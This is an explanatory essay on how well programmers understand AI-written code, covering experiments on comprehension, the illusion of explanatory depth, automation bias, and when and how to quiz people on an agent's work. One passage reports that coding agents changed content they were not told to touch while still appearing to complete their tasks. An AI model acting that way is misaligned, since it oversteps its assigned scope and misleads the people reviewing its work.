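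The students who built the browser game could accept the agent's edits file by file, accept them all with one click, or send the next request, which accepted everything automatically. The seven who accepted edits file by file at least some of the time averaged 78% on the quiz, and the six who let a new request accept them averaged 62%. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on an earlier test of web programming, so some of this gap reflects what they already knew, but a comparison that adjusted for prior knowledge also favored them. They still scored lower than the chatbot users, who averaged about 84%, so reading each edit may not make up for not having written the code.

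Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern among students using Copilot. The higher-scoring half went back to look at code they had just written or inserted 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. In the fault-finding experiment, people took longer per fault if more of their final code came from the AI chat, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts.

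The evidence conflicts on one habit, asking for explanations. Among the people learning Trio, those who asked for explanations tended to score high. But the six students who asked the game-building agent to explain the code averaged 64%, about the same as the 25 who pasted in the requirements. Some of the six may have asked because they were already lost. An explanation may also help only if the person uses it, for example to predict a result and check it.

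Alakmeh and colleagues go furthest in dividing people by how they use AI, arguing that similar average scores with and without AI hide three types of developer. Eight "AI-steered" students, who relied on AI to understand the system or plan the change, averaged 0.36 on comprehension. Ten "understanding-gated" students, who understood the system and planned the change themselves but often needed help to write the code, averaged 0.76. Three "self-sufficient" students, who needed no help, averaged 0.73.

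The researchers used the comprehension results to help assign students to types, so the types were likely to score differently, and these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, a good sketch of the system counted towards the more independent types. Three of the eight AI-steered students were in the group that had no AI during the experiment, so the label describes a general dependence rather than an effect of using AI on this task.

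How people performed without AI is better evidence. Of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT, four completed the registration feature. All 21 students then had to add a similar login feature without AI or web searches. All three self-sufficient students managed it, but none of the AI-steered students did. The login feature was hard for almost everyone, though, and none of the ten understanding-gated students finished it either, despite their high comprehension scores. Evidently, someone can understand how a system fits together and still be unable to write the code for it within a couple of hours.

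None of these comparisons can show that a style of use causes better understanding, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Someone who already understands programming well can ask sharper questions, notice odd lines and recheck them. To separate the effect of a habit from that of existing skill, researchers would have to assign the habit at random, for example by having some participants question the AI about its code before continuing.

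### Small tasks and older models

The five experiments tested 177 people, at least 90 of them students. Most participants had little reason to care about the code beyond the session. The students who built the game got course credit, and the people learning Trio received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. Developers might read the code more closely if they will have to repair it at night, or less closely if they have ten more changes waiting.

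The AI systems were also well behind those of late 2026. Two experiments used GPT-4o, one used GPT-4.1, and the fault-finding experiment used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. People often had to correct these systems or supply missing context, which forced them to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user than a chat does. Oertel and colleagues think people may learn less with a stronger model because they have fewer mistakes to correct. They also think the model's code may be closer to what people expected, and so easier to understand.

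Only the browser game experiment used an agent that edited the files by itself, and the main file of the finished games averaged about 125 lines, which a student could have read in a few minutes. None of the experiments shows how much people understand when an agent has worked for hours and changed dozens of files, which is too much to read that quickly. The experiments also didn't test professionals on a system they had known for years, where existing knowledge might make up for code they hadn't read.

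People might also have understood more if they had expected questions. The game builders didn't know about the quiz, and Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment so that participants wouldn't study the code unusually hard. They cite earlier experiments in which people remembered less after handing part of a task to an external aid, but the loss almost disappeared when participants knew a memory test was coming. The students who used Copilot are a partial counterexample, since they had already taken one comprehension test and could have guessed that another would follow, yet they scored no better on it. But they had only 30 minutes to build the feature, and nothing depended on their answers. Litt and Shihipar expect their quizzes and have to pass them, so these experiments may underestimate how much people in their position understand.

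## Why does the gap go unnoticed until someone asks?

A programmer who reads the payment code and finds the 3 attempts they asked for will usually stop there, because the change now makes sense. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) separates this sense of understanding from understanding itself, which he treats as the ability to work out what would happen if part of a thing were different. People use this feeling to judge when they know enough to stop looking, which is useful because nobody has time to study everything in depth, but the feeling can be wrong. A programmer who doesn't know about the client's own attempts can feel as sure as one who does, because nothing in the diff indicates that anything is missing.

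### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski both describe the procedure of their experiments, which went in this order:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
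2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of these work, showing how each step causes the next, and rated their understanding again.
3. They answered a diagnostic question, one that experts consider central to understanding the device, and rated themselves again.
4. They read a short expert explanation and, in light of it, rated once more how well they had understood the device at the start.

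Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly over the course of these steps, and that participants were often shocked by how little they knew.

The diagnostic question is a comprehension check. If someone has explained that a helicopter flies because its blades push air downwards, a diagnostic question might be how it goes from hovering to flying forward, which the explanation doesn't cover. The question differs from a check after AI work mainly because it concerns a familiar kind of machine, not a particular piece of work the person is about to use.

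The illusion is much weaker for some kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. One cause they proposed may explain the difference. People can easily tell whether they have recalled a capital's name, but they don't know in advance what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain, so they can't easily test themselves on it. Similarly, the manager with the sales forecast would notice if they couldn't remember December's figure, but could easily overlook that they don't know how the spreadsheet calculates it.

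Later experiments have found the illusion again, though it can be small. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 831 people. After participants tried to explain one item, their average rating for it fell from 3.99 to 3.60 in the first experiment, from 3.47 to 3.11 in the second and from 4.07 to 3.86 in the third. They had started near the middle of the scale, so they hadn't claimed to be experts. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) also reports the illusion for devices, in three studies with 607 people. The researchers expected power to make the illusion worse, but it had only a small effect, so there is little reason to think managers are much more prone to it than the people they manage.

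Two other findings by Meyers and colleagues complicate the usual account, in which trying to explain something reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of it. First, ratings of things people had not explained fell at least as much. After explaining a zipper, for example, people thought they knew less about how snow forms. Second, ratings also fell among people who explained nothing and only typed a description of a bedroom, so some of the drop comes from being asked twice. In the second experiment, their ratings fell by 0.19 points, about half as much as the ratings of explained devices. In the third, they fell by 0.15, compared with 0.21 for explained items.

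In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate everything on one page, which may have led them to compare the items. But in Wilson's experiment, too, ratings fell further for unexplained devices than for explained ones. Wilson also discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more moderate ones. This alone can't explain why the average falls, since low ratings should rise as high ones fall.

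So a person who feels less sure after a comprehension check may just have become more cautious about everything, without having discovered a particular gap. The marked answers are better evidence of a gap because they show which belief was wrong. The caution may not last either. When Wilson brought people back after a week, they again somewhat overrated their understanding, both of devices they had already explained and of new ones.

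### Why AI output feels understood

None of these experiments involved AI, but at least three of the causes psychologists have proposed for such illusions seem likely to apply to AI output.

One reason is that people mistake ease of reading or imagining for knowledge. Garry's *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes* describes six experiments in which people rated how well they understood processes such as the formation of rainbows. They tended to give higher ratings after seeing a related photo, such as a picture of a rainbow, which doesn't explain how rainbows form. Familiar words can have a similar effect. According to *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't*, an article for teachers from the American union AFT, people are more likely to think they know something if they recognise key words in the question. The wrapper's name,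 `charge_with_retry`, is made up entirely of words the programmer knows.

AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right, and a wrong explanation can feel as clear as a correct one. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2023) found that people could feel they understood a topic after watching a physics video that presented a common misconception as fact. More polish doesn't always strengthen the illusion, though. In an earlier experiment by Kulgemeyer and two colleagues, people felt they had understood a video and a written explanation about equally well.

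People can also take a working result as proof that they understand it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. English makes this confusion easy because "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a programmer who clicks the payment button and sees the payment go through has learned how to use the feature, but not what happens when the payment service fails.

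The experiments with AI only partly support this explanation. It fits the fault-finding experiment, where many participants felt they understood both of their working programs equally well. But the students whose agent built the browser game felt less sure of their code even though their games were more complete, so a working game evidently didn't convince them that they understood the code.

The third cause is that people can recognise a good explanation more easily than they can produce one. Rozenblit and Keil pointed out that people rarely have to give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. They also suggested that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they have in their heads. With the diff on the screen, a programmer can follow each line and may feel able to explain the change from memory. Wilson cites a 2016 study in which people who only reflected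 on whether they could explain something also lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but by less than people who wrote the explanation out. This fits the idea that people find out what they can't explain by trying to explain it.

Recognizing the right answer isn't always easy, however. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, asked people whether they could explain several concepts, and more than 70% said they could explain climate change. The survey then offered three possible definitions and three possible explanations, and only about 41% picked the ones that scientists accept. Multiple-choice questions can therefore reveal a gap too, if the wrong options are plausible.

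AI may also make the gap harder to notice because it is so easy to ask. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system. In one experiment Wilson describes, people rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher if they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to get. Programmers may feel the same way about code when they can still ask the agent that wrote it, although nobody seems to have tested this with coding agents.

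### Judging what an AI wrote

Overconfidence in one's understanding matters most when the AI's work is wrong. Some researchers have suggested that programmers could review a few AI-written assertions about what a piece of code should do instead of reading all of the code. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true at that point in a program and stops the program with an error if it isn't. This approach works only if programmers can tell a good assertion from a bad one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether they could.

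The 86 participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short Python functions. They could see each function and a description of what it should do, and they knew the function was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Asking them how sure they were would have told a colleague almost nothing about which of their judgments to trust. More experienced programmers didn't do noticeably better.

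In the hardest example, a function takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion looks reasonable but doesn't remove repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and stops the program. Trying those two lists would have exposed the fault, but only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function.

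Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more developers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where a developer decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. Developers had less reason to look for such an example when an assertion seemed fine, which helps explain why a gap can stay hidden until somebody asks. A question about a specific case makes a person work through that case even if they don't suspect anything.

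The time people took fits this explanation. In the main experiment, participants who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. In the think-aloud sessions, developers used intuition in 12 of their 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of their 11 mistakes.

The experiment can't show how often programmers accept mistakes in everyday work, because the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect assertion for every function, and the models that wrote these assertions, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were years out of date by 2026. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so people might meet fewer faults but find each one harder to spot.

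The results may partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists first studied this in pilots and other people who monitor automated equipment. Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI wrote, but also that showing a statement is false may take more thought than confirming a true one. Every assertion in the experiment came from an AI, so the results can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by telling some participants that a person had written the same assertions. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers said they were stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. This is the opposite of automation bias, but people can intend to be strict and still accept a plausible mistake.

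### Asking the AI to explain

Someone who isn't sure about AI-generated work will often ask the AI for a summary. For the payment code, it might read "Retries failed card payments, up to 3 attempts." This is true of the wrapper but leaves out the client's own attempts. The programmer now has two reasons to think the code sends at most 3 requests, the diff and the summary, but they aren't independent because both describe only the new code.

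Kaufman and Murali tested how incomplete explanations affect people by adding a comment to most of the assertions. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others were wrong, were too strict, or left out one of its conditions. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly when the comment left out a condition, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but participants were clearly less accurate with these incomplete comments than with exact ones. The incomplete comments made participants more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99), but not more accurate.

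Even the exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions with exact comments, perhaps because they were comparing the comment with the code. An accurate paraphrase can help someone read an assertion, but it doesn't show whether the assertion is right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't check the answer for themselves. They gave high school graduates eight difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and paid them a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw either the answers alone or the answers with one kind of explanation. The researchers report how many right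 answers each group accepted and how many answers it judged correctly overall, and the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from those two figures.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
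| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw an argument for the answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only the group that saw both sides accepted clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% is about six judgments and could easily be due to chance.

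Palod and colleagues write that one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw both sides (40.9%). Explanations of every kind helped a little overall, mainly because people accepted more of the right answers. One-sided explanations are riskier when someone needs to catch a mistake, since they didn't help people do that and may have made them worse at it.

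What the reader already knows also seems to matter. People who were familiar with a problem got the most from the AI's reasoning or a summary of it, while people who didn't think they could solve it did best with arguments on both sides. A programmer who knows the payment client well might need only a short summary of the wrapper to remember the client's own attempts. A newcomer would need someone, or the AI, to point out what could be wrong with the wrapper.

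An explanation can also help if the reader has to do something with it. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed trainee primary school teachers a video of about seven minutes on the physics of energy. On average, the trainees agreed afterwards that they had understood the topic (3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5), but they answered only about half the test questions correctly. One group also had to apply the ideas to new examples, such as a car driving up a hill, before taking the test. Their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30, while they scored about the same on the test as those who had only watched the video.

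The exercise made the trainees less confident without teaching them more. That was probably an improvement, because they had been too confident before, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who needed to know the physics. To learn more, they would presumably have had to find out which of their answers were wrong and why. Some of the drop in confidence may also have come from being asked twice, as in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, since the other group didn't rate its understanding a second time and some of the rating questions changed.

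A second study, with 175 students, partly addresses this problem by having two groups rate their understanding twice. One group had to repeat the video's explanation using the video's examples, and its average rating fell by 0.17. The other had to apply the ideas to new examples, and its rating fell by 0.36. Being asked twice can't explain that difference, because both groups were. If the same is true of AI-generated work, asking someone to restate the agent's summary would do less to correct their confidence than asking about a case the summary doesn't mention. Even after the exercise, though, neither group's ratings closely matched its test scores.

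### Do people know they have a gap?

Some people clearly don't notice a gap to investigate. The programmers who accepted faulty assertions were about as confident as those who caught them, and Berdy was sure that either label would exempt a pull request from the freeze.

Others know about the gap and carry on, like the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who let through code they only partly understood, or the students who preferred the agent that built their browser game even though they felt less sure of its code. These people have decided to accept the gap, sometimes sensibly. A student who will never open the game again loses little by not understanding its code.

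The same person can be in both positions, because people can know they have a gap without knowing where it is. Developers who say they only partly understand a change may be right about their understanding as a whole and still be certain of particular things that are false. The payment programmer might admit to never having opened the client's file and still answer "3" without hesitating, because it doesn't occur to them that the file is relevant to the question.

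The two problems need different remedies. A question about a specific case can correct a belief that the person didn't know was mistaken. It can also show someone who already expects a gap where to look, which may make the gap easy enough to close. But if people know what they are missing and don't have time to learn it, another question will only confirm what they have already said. They need more time, less work to approve, or a rule that stops them from going ahead.

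## What can questions after the work find that questions before it cannot?

Suppose the agent in the payment example asks before it starts, "How many attempts do you want?" The programmer says 3. That answer can't be wrong, because the question is about what the programmer wants. Once the code exists, someone can ask, "How many requests can one click send if the service never responds?" The programmer says 3 again, but this is wrong because the code can send 9.

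Nobody could have marked the second question beforehand, because until the agent chose an approach there was no actual behaviour to compare with the programmer's belief. The agent wrapped the payment client, which gives 9 requests. It could instead have changed the client's own settings, or switched off the client's attempts and added new ones, and neither would have given 9.

The client's own attempts existed before the work, so a programmer could have avoided the problem by asking about them, but only after suspecting that the client mattered. The later question is about what a click does, so it covers every part of the program that the click sets off, including parts nobody thought of. Anyone can also check the answer by simulating a dead payment service and counting the requests that reach it.

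### What exists only afterwards

The finished work contains choices that nobody asked the agent to make. The wrapper retries whenever the result isn't "ok". If that includes declined cards, the shop will submit each one three times, though the programmer only had an unresponsive service in mind. The wrapper also retries immediately, so all its attempts may fall within the same brief outage.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined 180 programs that AI models had written from ambiguous requests. Every program contained at least two unstated choices that affected its behaviour (3.8 on average), and 81% contained one about error handling. In one example, the request was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair existed. The request allowed both choices, but the first would surprise someone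 expecting the numbers. Clearer requests would presumably leave fewer such choices.

Wu calls questions asked in advance hypothetical because they concern what might matter, while questions about the finished code can concern what the model actually decided. Agents could ask about more of these choices first, but they rarely do. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Many turns need no question, so this figure doesn't show how many choices the agents made without asking.

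An agent may also do things not in the request or the plan. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed content they were not told to touch while still appearing to complete their tasks. In the worst result for coding tasks, they made unintended changes to the body of the code in 59% of cases. Some departures are sensible, such as when the agent finds a case the plan did not cover. Anthropic's field guide suggests having the agent record these in a notes file under "Deviations". The entries would make good quiz material because the person approved a plan that no longer describes the work.

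Finally, parts of a program can interact in ways that make it fail a requirement everyone understood. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs. Each agent first questioned a simulated client. Then one copy of the agent answered questions about the requirements while another wrote the software. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the first copy answered correctly but the second wrote faulty code.

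In one of these cases, the software had to report an error for a malformed history but return an empty result for a valid, empty one. The agent explained this rule correctly, but its code first converted any input into a list, which turned a malformed empty history into a valid one, so no error appeared. A person could make the same mistake as the payment programmer here, by knowing exactly what the software should do and assuming that it does. Asking what the code does with a malformed empty history would expose that assumption, whereas the person could answer another question about the requirement correctly and still hold it.

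### The case for asking earlier

A comprehension check does not test whether the goal was right. In the payment example, the client was already making up to 3 attempts before the agent started, so the shop had what the programmer asked for and was still losing sales. If the agent had looked at the client first, it could have asked, "The client already tries 3 times. Do you want more attempts, or longer gaps between them?" The programmer might then have asked for something more useful. After the work, the programmer could correctly answer "9" on a quiz, merge the wrapper, and still have the wrong fix.

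Mistakes are also easier to fix before there is any code. Anthropic's guide warns that small changes to a specification can lead to drastically different code, and that an agent may have difficulty undoing its earlier work. It recommends having the agent interview the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall design.

People also feel pressure to approve a finished product. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues let through code they only partly understood rather than redo it. If a programmer discovers the problem while discussing the request, there is no code to redo yet.

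Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much early questions can help. Software from two of the cheaper models passed all the tests on 6% and 5% of the tasks when the models couldn't question the client, and on 49% and 39% when they could ask questions before coding. When the models alternated between questions and code, the pass rates were only 26% and 13%. The researchers suggest that agents that learn new requirements halfway through may confuse them with their earlier assumptions.

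But when the agents finished their early questions, the client had fully explained only about a third to a half of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The two cheaper models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks even when they received the complete requirements at the start. These results concern whether the software was right. The clients were simulated, and nobody tested whether a person understood what the agents built.

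People can't always say in advance what they want, either. In the real conversations behind these tasks, clients revealed about 69% of the missing requirements in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. Anthropic's guide describes criteria that seem too obvious to a person to write down, but that they would recognise on sight. For these it recommends a quick mock-up, so the person can react to something before the real work starts.

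### Between the request and the merge

There are at least two useful moments in between. The first is after the agent has written a plan but no code. If the plan says "wrap the payment client and try up to 3 times", the agent can ask how many requests one click could send. Someone who reads the client's file can work out that the answer is 9 before there is any code to throw away. Some developers have an agent quiz them on difficult plans because it is easy to skim a long plan and miss a problem.

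People can find a plan convincing even when it is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used AI agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Involving people in planning and execution helped correct flawed plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't bring their trust into line with whether the outcome was right. The researchers think plausible plans may have misled them. In some tasks, involving people made the plan worse. Participants edited plans but took no quiz, so the experiment didn't test whether questions about the plan would have helped.

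Even someone who has studied a plan closely can find problems later. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) compared students who traced their plans by hand on an example before coding with students who only planned. The tracers passed an average of 61 of 178 tests and the others passed 79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students in both groups said that writing the code revealed problems they had missed while planning, and one described an "epiphany when writing the code". When an agent writes the code, the agent runs into these problems instead and the person may never hear about them, so a quiz on the plan can't replace one on the result.

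The second moment comes when the agent has written the code but hasn't yet put it into the project. An experimental system called the Explanation Gate asks its question at this point. The person's answer can now be checked against what the code does, and they haven't built anything on top of it yet. The agent has already spent time on the work, but that may matter little for a small change. For a large one, the person may feel almost as much pressure to accept it as they would just before merging.

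### Before or after seeing the code

The closest experimental test of timing comes from programming education. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of making learners think about code an AI had written for them. Some techniques made learners do this before they saw the code, and others afterwards.

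In their first study, 82 students worked in eight groups of 10 or 11. Each group practised with one technique, then wrote similar programs without AI. Students who only received code and an explanation averaged 31.5% on these programs. Students who chose each next step before seeing the corresponding line averaged 58.3%, and those who traced the visible code and predicted its values averaged 54.1%. With so few people in each group, none of the techniques was significantly better than receiving the code and explanation, and the researchers estimated they would have needed 153 students.

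Another technique closely resembled a comprehension check. Students saw the code, then answered three to five short questions about parts of it before they could use it. Several said this made them think harder, but one complained that it covered only "surface level knowledge" and small parts of the code rather than the whole.

The second study compared improved versions of the two most promising techniques. All 42 students used both, as well as ordinary AI-generated code with no required questions. In Lead-and-Reveal, they explained in words what the next step should do before seeing the line of code for it. In Trace-and-Predict, they saw all the code, predicted the values it would produce with a sample input, and explained what parts of it were for. After each exercise, they rated how confident they were that they could write or modify similar code without AI. Later they filled in missing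 lines in similar programs.

| | Lead-and-Reveal (before seeing the code) | Trace-and-Predict (after seeing it) | No required questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between confidence and test score | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Average test score | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Task load, from 0 to 100 | 59.6 | 67.1 | 58.9 |
| Average time on the exercise | 14 min | 21 min | 8 min |

A correlation of 1 would mean that more confident students always scored higher, and 0 would mean that confidence and scores were unrelated. Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal made students better at judging their own ability without making the exercise feel harder. Trace-and-Predict took longer and felt more demanding. The differences in test scores could be due to chance.

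The evidence for better self-judgment is weak. Only the correlation of 0.26 was statistically significant, and the researchers didn't test whether it was significantly higher than the other two. Its p-value of 0.017 is also consistent with counting each of the 42 students twice, once per test task, for a total of 84 data points. Counting each student once would give a p-value of about 0.10 for the same correlation, which is not significant by the usual standard.

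The study measured how well students thought they could write similar code and how well they actually did. Unlike a comprehension check, it didn't test whether they knew what the AI's own program would do in a particular case. A programmer could get better at writing retry code in general without learning that this shop's client already makes 3 attempts. The researchers also assumed the AI's code was correct, so the study can't show which technique would help people notice a fault.

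In both techniques, students answered questions after the AI had written the code, and "before" meant only that they hadn't seen it yet. The system drew its questions from the finished code and marked the answers against it, which an agent can't do before it starts work. So the study doesn't support replacing a later quiz with an early interview. It does suggest that an agent could ask people to predict what finished code does before they read it.

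The payment programmer, for instance, could answer the question about requests before opening the diff. That would record what they believed before the `range(3)` on the screen could influence them. The question should be about behaviour, such as how many requests the finished code sends, because that has only one right answer. In the first study, a student using Lead-and-Reveal felt like they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing", because there can be several good ways to write the next step.

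No later experiment seems to have questioned people about the same agent-written change at different times and then tested what they knew about it.

### Questions before and after reading

Psychologists have used ordinary texts to compare questions asked before and after reading much more directly. Latimier, Riegert and colleagues (2019), in *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?*, gave 285 adults an online lesson about DNA in seven parts. One group answered questions before reading each part, another answered them afterwards, and a third read the material twice. Everyone took a test a week later.

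People questioned after reading scored 66% on the practised questions, compared with 60% for those questioned beforehand and 53% for those who only read. On new questions, the scores were 43%, 37% and 37%, so only questioning after reading helped people with material they hadn't practised. The group questioned beforehand did worse than the group questioned afterwards, even though it spent more time on the lesson.

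*Pretesting Versus Posttesting* (Pan and Sana, 2021) found, in five experiments with 1,573 people, that those who answered questions before reading a passage generally remembered more than those who answered them afterwards. In the first four experiments, the advantage was small for facts the questions had covered (d = 0.30) and smaller for other facts (d = 0.14).

One important difference is whether people could find the correct answers after being questioned. Latimier and colleagues showed the answers immediately, but in most of Pan and Sana's experiments, people questioned after reading got no corrections and couldn't return to the passage. People questioned beforehand could look for the answers as they read. In Pan and Sana's fifth experiment, some people reread the passage after answering, and they did about as well as those questioned first. The delay before the final test may matter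 too, since it was a week in one study and between five minutes and two days in the other.

In two more recent studies, people learned about as much overall whether questions came before or after study. *Testing before learning* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025) used pairs of words, and *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* (James and Storm, 2025) used true-or-false questions about short historical texts. But in the second study, people were more likely to give a false statement as their answer later if they had seen it after reading the text. In the first experiment, they did so 19% of the time when they had seen it after reading and 13% when they had seen it before. Showing people the true version straight after they answered made these errors much rarer.

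In all of these experiments, the text was finished before anyone answered a question. The results can help someone decide whether to take a quiz before or after reading an agent's code, but not whether to ask questions before the agent writes it. For a quiz on finished code, the order seems to matter less than being able to go back to the code after answering. Someone who misses a question about payment requests should see the right answer and then look at the client's file. If they close the quiz and merge the code instead, they may remember the wrong answer.

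A quiz can also help people judge what they know. In experiments, people judged their comprehension of a text more accurately after answering questions about it than before. Psychologists call this postdiction superiority. Their judgments didn't become more accurate as they took more tests, though, which suggests that the benefit comes from trying to answer questions about that particular text, not from getting used to being tested.

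If AI-generated work is similar, a programmer who has taken twenty quizzes would still need questions about the twenty-first change to judge how well they understand it. Even then, a programmer who correctly answers three questions about retries has good reason to feel confident about retries, but has learned little about whether they understand the refund code.

### Choosing when to ask

In the payment example, a few short questions could serve different purposes at different times.

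| When | Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Should the shop try a declined card again? | Telling the agent what the programmer wants |
| When there is a plan | Which parts of the program will make attempts, and how many each? | Finding a bad design before there is any code |
| Before reading the finished code | How many requests can one click send if the service never answers? | Recording what the programmer expects, to compare with what the code does |
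| After reading it, before merging | How many times could the customer pay if the payments succeed but the replies get lost? | Finding out whether the programmer can now work out a new case |

Few changes warrant all four. If the request is vague but the code will be short and separate from everything else, most of the risk is in getting the goal wrong, so the programmer should spend the time on early questions. If the request is precise but affects an old and complicated program, the programmer may have nothing useful to add beforehand but could learn a lot from questions afterward.

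## How is a good check written, run and marked?

There is no standard way to write a comprehension check. Some developers have published a quiz tool or the instructions they give their agents, and researchers have described the quizzes in their experiments. Together they suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose which parts of the work deserve a check, by how much harm a misunderstanding could do.
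2. List the behaviours that matter in those parts.
3. Write questions about them.
4. Fix the right answers, if possible by running the work and recording what it does.
5. Have the person answer without help.
6. Treat each mismatch between an answer and the key as a finding, and trace its cause.

The published tools tend to be weakest at the first step, where many go by the size of the change, and at the fourth, where many accept what an AI says about the answers without checking it.

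### Choosing what to ask about

By default, dkamm's PR Quiz skips any pull request with fewer than 100 changed lines and ignores files that a program generated. *Quiz Gate* (nbbaier, 2026), a set of instructions for coding agents, sets the limit at about 20 lines and also exempts typo fixes, library updates and small changes to settings. These exemptions are sensible because people soon stop taking a quiz seriously if it asks about trivia.

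But the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The payment change adds seven lines and removes one, so neither tool would normally ask about it, although it could charge a customer three times. A change to a setting can be even shorter and do more damage. If someone raised the payment client's own limit from 3 attempts to 10, a single click could send 30 requests.

It makes more sense to start with what could go wrong if the person were mistaken, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the harm could be undone. A button in the wrong colour does little harm, and the first person who opens the page will see it. The extra payment requests could go unnoticed for months and then cost customers money during an outage.

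The next step is to list what the person needs to know about the risky parts. *Quizzing the Session*, another set of instructions for agents, has the agent write this list before it asks any questions, using the conversation, the diff and the code's recent history. The list covers the original problem, the solution and the wider context, including what the change affects elsewhere and what could break. nbbaier's instructions tell the agent to look first at any notes it kept about departures from the plan and gaps in the specification.

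In the payment example, a list drawn only from the diff would leave out the client. To find the client, someone has to follow a click from the button to the payment service and write down every part of the program it passes through. An agent can do this quickly if asked, but may not do it unprompted.

### What each kind of question can find

The questions in published quizzes fall into roughly five kinds.

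| Kind of question | Example from the payment code | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which function does the payment button now call? | The person didn't read the change, or has forgotten it |
| Purpose | What is the wrapper for? | They don't know why the code is there |
| Tracing a case | The first call to the client fails and the second works. How many calls does the wrapper make? | They can't follow the code step by step |
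| Effect of a change | If someone deleted the lines that stop the loop after a success, how many times would a customer pay? | They don't know what depends on those lines |
| Failure | How many requests can one click send if the service never answers? | They don't know how the system behaves when something outside it goes wrong |

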